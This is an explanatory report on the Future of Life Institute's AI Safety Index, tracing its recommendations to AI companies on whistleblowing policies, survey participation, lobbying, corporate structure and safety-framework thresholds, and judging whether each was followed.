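# The FLI AI Safety Index: its recommendations to AI companies and whether they were followed

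## How the Index makes recommendations, and how to judge whether one was followed

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes it about twice a year. FLI staff gather evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies and proposes improvements. FLI has published four editions: December 2024, Summer 2025 (July), Winter 2025 (December) and Summer 2026 (July). On 2 December 2026, FLI's home page still listed only the Summer 2026 edition, with no sign of a Winter 2026 one.

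Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, chairs FLI, which was founded in 2014. It has more than 35 staff, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its press release for the Winter 2025 edition. According to the Summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), FLI grades companies because they have a stronger incentive to behave responsibly and to "close the gap between safety commitments and real-world actions" if the public can see and compare what they do about risk. FLI uses the recommendations to show a company where to start.

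### From evidence to a grade

For each edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chooses which companies to assess. For Summer 2026, it consulted a public leaderboard of model quality from 11 April 2026, looked at which companies were still investing in the most advanced models, and made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia (FLI, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

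FLI also chooses indicators. An indicator is a single practice or result on which companies can differ, for instance whether outsiders test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and, since Summer 2026, real incidents and military use
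- safety frameworks, a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it does when a model reaches them
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

FLI staff then collect the evidence. Most of it is public: research papers, policies, press investigations, benchmark scores, and model cards (documents that companies publish with a model to report its abilities and safety tests). Other nonprofits also help, including SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management and supplied the indicators for safety frameworks. To fill the gaps, FLI sends each company a survey. It had 85 questions in 2024, 34 in Summer 2025 and 35 in Summer 2026. The recent versions focus on whistleblowing rules, external testers and companies' internal use of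 new models.

All this goes into grading sheets, which list the staff's findings for each company on each indicator and link to the sources. FLI publishes the sheets as an appendix, so readers can check what information the reviewers were given.

The reviewers are mostly academics, with a few people from nonprofits. They give each company a letter grade in each domain, based on a written standard and not on a curve. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

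Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the US scale, where A+ is 4.3, C is 2.0 and F is 0. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores, weighted equally, to get a company's overall score. In December 2024, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, a C.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
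|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Evidence cut-off | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
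| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

These figures come from the scorecards. The body text of the Summer 2026 report differs from its scorecard in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+, and it lists the best existential safety grade as C- instead of the scorecard's D+.

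### From grades to recommendations

Reviewers can add a short justification and suggestions to each grade, and FLI condenses these for publication. The way the Index presents its recommendations has changed a good deal. The December 2024 edition has no list of them. They are scattered through the findings on each domain, and many come from a single reviewer and concern no particular company. One reviewer wanted larger trials of whether access to a model helps people do harm, and several wanted outside review of safety frameworks. In the conclusion, FLI urged the other companies to copy Google DeepMind's watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated.

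Since Summer 2025 each company has had its own list of recommendations. The first lists had two items (Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu AI) to four (Google DeepMind), plus one item for all companies. FLI presented them as examples of how a company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". FLI's Winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* put "progress highlights" above each list, naming what the company had improved. The web version of the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* keeps the wording about modest effort but has no item for all companies.

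"Modest effort" describes some items better than others. Publishing an existing policy takes little work, but rebuilding lost safety teams (on OpenAI's list in Summer 2025) and greatly increasing safety research (on Meta's) take much more. The lists are also not fully tailored to each company. In Summer 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three items in the same words, and two of xAI's three items largely repeat each other. The percentage of recommendations followed would therefore mean very little. Tracing one kind of request at a time through the editions is more informative.

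### The four verdicts

Four verdicts describe what became of a recommendation:

- **Followed**: the company did what the reviewers asked, in the form they asked for, and its own documents or a later edition show it.
- **Partly followed**: the company did some of it, or a weaker version. A company that should have published a policy and only described it to FLI belongs here.
- **Not followed**: nothing public shows that the company acted. A promise to act later does not change this.
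- **Reversed**: the company weakened the very thing that reviewers had asked it to strengthen.

The cut-off for Winter 2025 came less than four months after FLI published the Summer 2025 lists, so a company that needed six months to act would have appeared to have done nothing. The companies' own later documents therefore count as evidence alongside the next edition. A few requests are too vague to judge. In Winter 2025, for example, reviewers asked Meta to foster a culture that takes frontier-level risks more seriously, and it is hard to think of a document that would show whether Meta did.

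A company's grades don't reliably show whether it followed its recommendations, because grades also change for other reasons. Only four reviewers have sat on all four panels: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The indicators changed with every edition, and the two that FLI added in Summer 2026, on safety incidents and military use, can lower a company's grade regardless of whether it followed its recommendations. Each edition also added a company, which makes rankings hard to compare.

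Changes in a company's score do not reliably show whether it followed a recommendation. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all without the company publishing the safety framework that reviewers repeatedly asked for. Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, although reviewers found that it had retreated from its pledge to pause development if risks grew too high. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03.

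### Objections to the Index

FLI is a campaigning organisation. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that it had recruited public figures from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which its website advertises next to Cumming's release. The reviewers tend to share its views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes several of them as researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, and Tegmark invited the first panel. Since Winter 2025, one indicator has recorded whether a company endorses the superintelligence statement, so a company can earn credit for agreeing with FLI's campaign.

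FLI responds that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, leaves the grading to them and publishes the evidence, which answers part of the objection. A panel with more sceptics might well have graded existential safety differently, and might have made different recommendations. But the verdicts on whether recommendations were followed are less exposed to this bias than the grades, because whether a company has published a policy does not depend on anyone's view of AI risk. There is also little sign of favouritism towards past supporters. Elon Musk supported FLI in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but his company xAI has never scored above a D.

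A second weakness is that most of the evidence is what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims, has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and leaves out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely reveal it. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the reports did not take "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" into account, according to an article archived by News Sniffer, *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. The survey exists to capture such efforts, though, and Future of Life Institute (2025) lists no reply from Google DeepMind for that edition. How much the objection matters depends on what reviewers requested. An unpublished document does not satisfy a request to publish, however good it is. But if reviewers asked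 for a change in internal practice, "not followed" can only mean that no public trace of the change exists.

Mistral, the French company that came last in Summer 2026, told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can run and modify the models themselves and build in the safety controls they need. Mistral argues that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe, and that open models act as a check on this. Its objection is fair for some indicators. One covers whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of a model, which a company can hardly do after giving away the weights. In December 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for releasing weights on these grounds, though they also granted that openness might reduce the concentration of power. But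 the Index's three recommendations to Mistral are to publish a safety framework and governance structure, to engage with existential safety, and to do better on safety benchmarks. Mistral could follow the first two and still release the weights of all its models.

### Whether the Index was the cause

Even a recommendation that a company followed to the letter may have had nothing to do with the change. Companies were under several other pressures at the same time, and many of these pushed in the same direction:

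- At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing. All six companies in the first edition had signed.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code through which companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks.
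- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, which FLI counted in July 2026 among the state laws in force or due to take effect, requires independent audits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

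The Index's overlap with laws and earlier pledges is partly deliberate, since FLI shows its reviewers which legal provisions and pledges correspond to which indicators. Sometimes a recommendation repeats an earlier promise. In Summer 2025, for example, the Index recommended that Zhipu AI publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. If Zhipu had done so, the reason could have been the Seoul pledge, the Index or neither. The evidence that the Index influenced a company is stronger when a change matches the wording of a recommendation, comes soon after it, and was not already called for by a law or earlier pledge. It is strongest when the company names the Index as a reason. Only replies to the Index's survey can clearly be attributed to the Index, because the survey would not exist without it.

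Tegmark believes the Index is influencing the companies. In December 2025 he told Kulp that the industry had begun to take it more seriously, citing the survey replies and Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be in a position to know, but he also has an interest in saying so, and no company appears to have confirmed it in public. Asked by The Philadelphia Inquirer about the Winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, but did not credit the Index. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response.

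## Whistleblowing policies, survey answers, company structure and lobbying

In Summer 2025, reviewers recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta each publish "a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Such a policy sets out how staff can report concerns and how the company protects them when they do. This recommendation is easier to check than most items in the Index, because anyone can look for the policy on the company's website.

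According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy only after press reports exposed its non-disparagement clauses, which stopped staff from criticising the company. There were also public disputes over clauses that let OpenAI claw back equity, and in June 2024 a "Right to Warn" movement called for stronger whistleblower rights. OpenAI told FLI in 2026 that its staff agreements no longer contain non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee have each promised not to disparage the other.

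### What a good policy contains

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Most come from an international standard (ISO 37002), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. A company that met every criterion would protect former staff and contractors as well as employees, and would let investigators reply to anonymous reports. It would offer a way to report that bypasses senior executives, for instance directly to a board committee. Its policy would list the kinds of retaliation it forbids and state that confidentiality agreements cannot block a report about safety. The company would acknowledge each report within seven days, give feedback within three months and allow appeals. Four of the criteria are specific to AI, such as protection for staff who report that the company has broken its own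 safety framework or deceived outside evaluators.

Publication matters because outsiders can then spot terms that would deter people from reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to flag risks, gives another reason in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025): insiders had first reported the problem inside their company in 75% of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. Most people report internally first anyway, so the 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds. But it does mean that staff usually depend on the company's own channel when they are most exposed.

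### How Anthropic came to publish

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy was still private when FLI surveyed the company for the Winter 2025 edition, but Anthropic said it expected "to share more publicly in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Reviewers counted this promise as progress in the edition, which came out in December. Anthropic had published a policy by 18 December, when AIWI wrote about it, roughly five months after FLI first asked for one in the Index.

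The document covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through an outside tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised to monitor and review how well it complies with the policy, which AIWI says no other frontier AI company had publicly promised. In 2026 Anthropic posted an updated version of the document that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible breaches.

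But reviewers had asked for a full policy. Anthropic told FLI in 2026 that a separate internal policy, which it has not published, covers violations of the law and of other company rules. OpenAI's public policy covers both kinds of report. Anthropic therefore came close to following the recommendation but followed it only partly. FLI is more lenient and counts two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as having published a whistleblowing policy.

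Regulation may have prompted Anthropic to publish its policy, so the Index was not necessarily the cause. AIWI describes Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which seems generous because California had enacted SB 53 three months earlier. The law requires developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the investigation. It also forbids retaliation against staff who tell the authorities about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. These rules explain why a company would improve its channels, but they do not require it to publish a policy. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, comes closer to requiring publication, since it lists posting the policy on the company's website as one way to make it available to workers.

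AIWI had launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, the same month as the Summer edition, with more than 35 signatories. The campaign made the same demand as the Index, and AIWI also helps FLI assess the quality of whistleblowing policies, so the effects of the campaign and the Index are nearly impossible to separate. The best evidence that the Index had an effect is that Anthropic promised to publish its policy in its reply to FLI's survey. The Index probably contributed, but there is no evidence that Anthropic would have kept the policy private without it.

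### The other companies

Google DeepMind partly followed the recommendation. It described its whistleblowing policy in the Winter 2025 survey but has not made the policy public. Google's public code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In 2026 the company told FLI that nothing had changed. Reviewers may have made it easier for the company to keep the policy private when, in Winter 2025, they praised it for sharing details and dropped the request from its list.

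Meta also partly followed this recommendation. It told FLI in 2026 that all its personnel can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and that its public code of conduct summarises the policy. FLI found the policy mentioned in the code but could not retrieve the policy itself. Meta has published a harassment policy and runs a reporting hotline. It says it is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework.

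xAI's case is weaker. It described its arrangements in the Winter 2025 survey, and its safety framework mentions protection for staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That is just enough for "partly followed", but the details it gave earned only 1.0 out of 10 for quality.

In Winter 2025, reviewers first asked Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to each establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. None had done so by June 2026. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions, and FLI found nothing from DeepSeek. The code of ethics of Alibaba's parent group mentions whistleblower rules and forbids retaliation, but the group filed it with US regulators in 2014, long before the recommendation. The three companies had less than six months before the evidence cut-off, though Anthropic needed only about five. China also has no legal framework for protecting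 whistleblowers, so the companies faced little domestic pressure to adopt a policy.

### Policy and practice

The five companies that gave FLI the most information scored as follows in Summer 2026:

| Average score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
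| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind scores higher than OpenAI even though it has not published its whistleblowing policy, because FLI gives credit for survey answers. Outsiders can judge the policy's quality only from Google DeepMind's own description of it.

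Companies do best at receiving reports and worst at following up on them. No company showed that it monitors for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, has outsiders certify its system, or measures how well the system works. Only OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within seven days. Anthropic scored zero on this and on giving feedback within three months, although SB 53 requires monthly updates for reports that fall under the law. FLI gives a zero wherever it finds no information, so companies may do some of these things without FLI having found a record of them.

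The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with their whistleblowing policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had written a memoir about the company, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left.

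The dispute concerns a memoir, not a warning about an AI system, so it is indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an AI researcher. Still, a researcher deciding whether to speak up would probably consider it, and Meta scored zero on exempting safety reports from such agreements. Reviewers asked Meta for transparent whistleblower protections in Winter 2025, and in Summer 2026 they asked it to strengthen those protections and "align culture with policy".

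Much of the evidence against the other companies is also only loosely related to AI safety. Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. In one Google case, a sales employee said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. In another, which is closer to the subject, an AI engineer says Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes this. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as its reason. These cases justify doubts about reporting culture, but they are weak evidence of what happens to someone who reports a dangerous model. FLI found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic, which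 gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

### Answering the survey

The number of companies that gave substantive answers to FLI's survey rose from apparently two in 2024 to three in Summer 2025 (OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) and five in Winter 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them. It stayed at five in Summer 2026, when Meta replied for the first time and xAI stopped replying.

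Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the survey without a specific recommendation from reviewers. In Winter 2025 reviewers told Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it, and only Meta did. This is one of the clearest successes of the Index, because the request was specific, Meta met it within one edition, and no law or earlier pledge called for it. Meta may have changed its mind because its new managers were more receptive. Reviewers noticed a shift in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership in 2025.

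xAI's silence does not count as "reversed", since reviewers had never asked it to keep replying, but it did cost them information. For its whistleblowing rules, for example, FLI had to reuse xAI's answers from the previous edition. SpaceX had confirmed its acquisition of xAI in February 2026, two months before FLI sent out the survey, though nothing public links the two events.

A reply is also not always informative. Z.ai and Google DeepMind both skipped the whistleblowing section in 2026 by stating that nothing had changed.

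### Signing the EU Code of Practice

In Winter 2025, reviewers told Meta to sign the EU's Code of Practice and told Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to consider signing it. By June 2026, Meta had declined and the three Chinese companies had taken no public position, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the four had followed the advice, unless one of the Chinese companies considered signing and decided against it, which no public document shows.

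Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Index had not recommended that any of them sign.

One of the index's recommendations to Meta was to complete the survey, sign the Code and take part in international voluntary standards efforts. Meta completed the survey but refused to sign the Code, and it submitted no report to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers disclose their safety practices. Answering the survey commits a company to very little compared with signing the Code, which exposes it to scrutiny from a regulator.

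### OpenAI's structure and safety teams

In Summer 2025, reviewers asked OpenAI to keep its non-profit controls strong and to rebuild its lost safety teams. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control to raise money. That company capped the returns of investors and employees, and any value above the cap was to go to the non-profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the for-profit. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the chairman of the non-profit's board announced that the non-profit would keep control.

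OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds shares in it that were then worth about $130 billion. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, remains a committee of the Foundation.

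OpenAI partly followed this recommendation. It kept the most important control, but the Foundation's protection against financial pressure now depends on a shareholding instead of its old claim to everything above the cap. A shareholder also gains when the company grows, which is the kind of pressure that worried reviewers. In Winter 2025 they considered the new structure better than "a pure for-profit corporation", according to the Future of Life Institute. That is a weaker standard than their recommendation, which was to preserve the strength of OpenAI's earlier structure, and that structure was stricter about financial pressure.

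The Index can hardly be credited for the control that OpenAI's nonprofit kept. OpenAI had promised to preserve that control two months before the Summer 2025 edition came out, under pressure from critics who had been appealing to the attorneys general.

The request that OpenAI rebuild its safety teams is harder to judge. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI named two leaders of technical safety research, for safety systems and for alignment, and listed work on interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and the oversight of AI systems. FLI's summary gives no staff numbers for these teams, whereas Z.ai told FLI that its safety team has more than ten technical staff. OpenAI clearly has safety teams, but this information does not show whether it replaced the people who had left. The verdict is "not followed" because there is no public evidence that OpenAI rebuilt the teams. Reviewers dropped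 the request in Winter 2025 without crediting OpenAI with any progress on it.

The AI Safety Index never gave xAI similar advice about its legal structure, even though xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 and still called itself a benefit corporation in court a year later.

### Lobbying on state safety laws

In Winter 2025, reviewers told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce lobbying against state laws on AI safety. FLI itself campaigns for AI regulation, which matters most for this recommendation because a company can oppose a state law in good faith. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all argued for federal rules instead of rules that vary by state, and even Anthropic said it would prefer a federal standard when it endorsed SB 53.

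Much of the lobbying that reviewers objected to had already happened. SB 53 was law when the reviewers made their request, and the RAISE Act became law in the same month. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, had opposed SB 53, and groups with ties to Google had opposed the RAISE Act. The reviewers describe OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, but FLI's evidence sheet lists "no public stance". The difference may come from a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global rules rather than add separate ones.

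Illinois's SB 315 is therefore the first real test. OpenAI endorsed the bill, arguing that states should share a common baseline. Google took no position in its own name, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which it belongs, filed comments against the bill in May 2026.

OpenAI partly followed the recommendation. Its endorsement was a change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill. But reviewers complained that it had reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and they pointed to its connection with Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Future of Life Institute reports that Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before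 release and liability rules. By May 2026 the super PAC had spent almost $16 million to support candidates who favour a national framework. OpenAI's head of global affairs says that the company does not directly fund any super PAC. Brockman's involvement is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be, though it is hard to treat as unrelated. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI guardrails.

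Google DeepMind did not follow the recommendation, although the evidence is indirect. A trade association represents many companies, so its position does not show how hard Google itself lobbied. Meta belongs to the same association and had opposed the RAISE Act through several groups, yet reviewers never told it to lobby less. In Summer 2025, the reviewers had also asked Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. A year later, they still saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says publicly about AI risk and how Google acts in politics, and they called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

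## Safety frameworks, measurable thresholds, pause pledges and plans to control AGI

A safety framework can burden a company far more than a whistleblowing policy or a survey reply, because it commits the company in advance to protect or hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Reviewers have asked companies to publish such frameworks, make the thresholds in them measurable, give somebody the power to enforce them, and keep their promises to pause. They have also asked every company for a plan to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Five of the nine companies have now published a framework, but the leading companies have backed away from their promises to pause.

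### Publishing a framework

All six companies in the December 2024 edition had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month.

| | First published | Version graded in Summer 2026 | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
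| Anthropic | September 2023 | April 2026 | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | F | D+ | D+ | D |

The companies had agreed in Seoul to a deadline of February 2025. The first edition of the Index came out only two months before that and did not ask Meta or xAI by name for a framework, so the Seoul pledge is a better explanation for the timing of their frameworks.

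In Summer 2025, reviewers told xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published the final version about five weeks later, on 20 August. It followed the recommendation only partly, because its framework still fell well short of the other two. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI worked out how an attack might unfold only for biological and chemical weapons. It listed safeguards without saying which test result would trigger them.

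Reviewers have asked Z.ai and DeepSeek for a safety framework three times, and Alibaba Cloud twice, but none of the three had published one by June 2026. All three have signed Chinese industry commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". China regulates AI directly and expects less self-governance from companies, which partly excuses them. This excuse is weakest for Z.ai, which had voluntarily promised a framework in Seoul. Mistral had no framework either, but reviewers did not ask it for one until July 2026.

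The grades mostly reflect how thorough a framework is, and to a lesser extent how firmly it binds the company. Anthropic received its best grade yet, a B-, for the version of its framework in which it dropped its pledge to pause. Reviewers credited the framework's definitions, detailed threat analysis and plans for outside review.

### Making thresholds measurable

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Most companies describe theirs in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Two careful evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was significant.

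A hypothetical measurable threshold might require a company to add safeguards if science graduates with access to its model complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work at least twice as often as graduates who have only a search engine. Anyone could check the result by running the trial, but the choice of "twice" would still be arbitrary. To tie it to risk, the company would have to estimate how much such a doubling raises the yearly chance of, say, an attack that kills more than a thousand people, and declare in advance how large an increase it would accept.

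Reviewers want both steps. One reviewer asked for clearer thresholds in December 2024. The Winter 2025 index recommended measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the Summer 2026 index recommended them to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Reviewers had praised Meta's "clear thresholds" seven months before they asked it for measurable ones.

Many of the numbers in the frameworks define only how bad an outcome must be to count, not how likely it may become before a company has to act. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in a separate framework written to comply with the law.

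A few thresholds come closer to what reviewers want:

- Meta uses scores on hacking tests. A model that scores below a set level on simple challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, and a model above it moves on to harder ones. Meta discloses no such levels for chemical and biological weapons.
- xAI has numerical limits for chemical and biological risks and for loss of control, but it does not connect them to particular threats or safeguards.
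- Anthropic has a partly numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Applying this definition takes much judgement. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not cross this part of the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start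 of runaway self-improvement. This means AI could do much of the research without crossing it.

Anthropic has made the fullest case against fixing numbers in advance. Its early policy set more specific requirements, such as a sixfold safety margin between current models and the danger level. Anthropic dropped such details in October 2024, two months before the first edition of the Index. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off alarms too early, that the best tests change often, and that the science was too immature to justify an exact margin.

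Reviewers argue that without numerical thresholds, the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute adds that clear thresholds stop companies from improvising under pressure. Stuart Russell went further in Winter 2025, asking for proof that companies can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI below one in a hundred million, a standard he takes from nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

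Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This confirms that the measurements are immature, but it also confirms the reviewers' worry, since a company was clearing its own model by criteria that outsiders could not apply. Immature science is a better reason to revise numbers often than to publish none. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so it could also have updated a number.

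Anthropic partly followed the recommendation. Besides the threshold for automated research, it made its threshold for novel weapons more concrete, using COVID-19 as the yardstick for harm. OpenAI and xAI did not follow it, and by June 2026 neither had revised its framework since the request. Google DeepMind did not follow it either. It revised its framework in April 2026 and added early-warning levels, but the Future of Life Institute found the thresholds "qualitative throughout".

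### Who can stop a release

A threshold does little if nobody can enforce it against executives who want to release the model. At OpenAI, staff test each model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel also reviews a second report on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can override the panel, and in Summer 2026 reviewers asked OpenAI to remove that power.

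In Winter 2025, reviewers asked Google DeepMind to clarify how its internal bodies relate to each other and how it acts when a model crosses a threshold. The company did not follow this recommendation. Its April 2026 framework leaves the review before release to "the appropriate governance function", and reviewers still could not tell which body could halt a release independently of the executives. They asked for an executive risk officer.

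Meta and xAI did not either. Reviewers had asked Meta for oversight bodies with real power, but found that its new framework gives the board no say over releases. They had asked xAI to assign responsibilities, but found that it had not defined who makes decisions, and they called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

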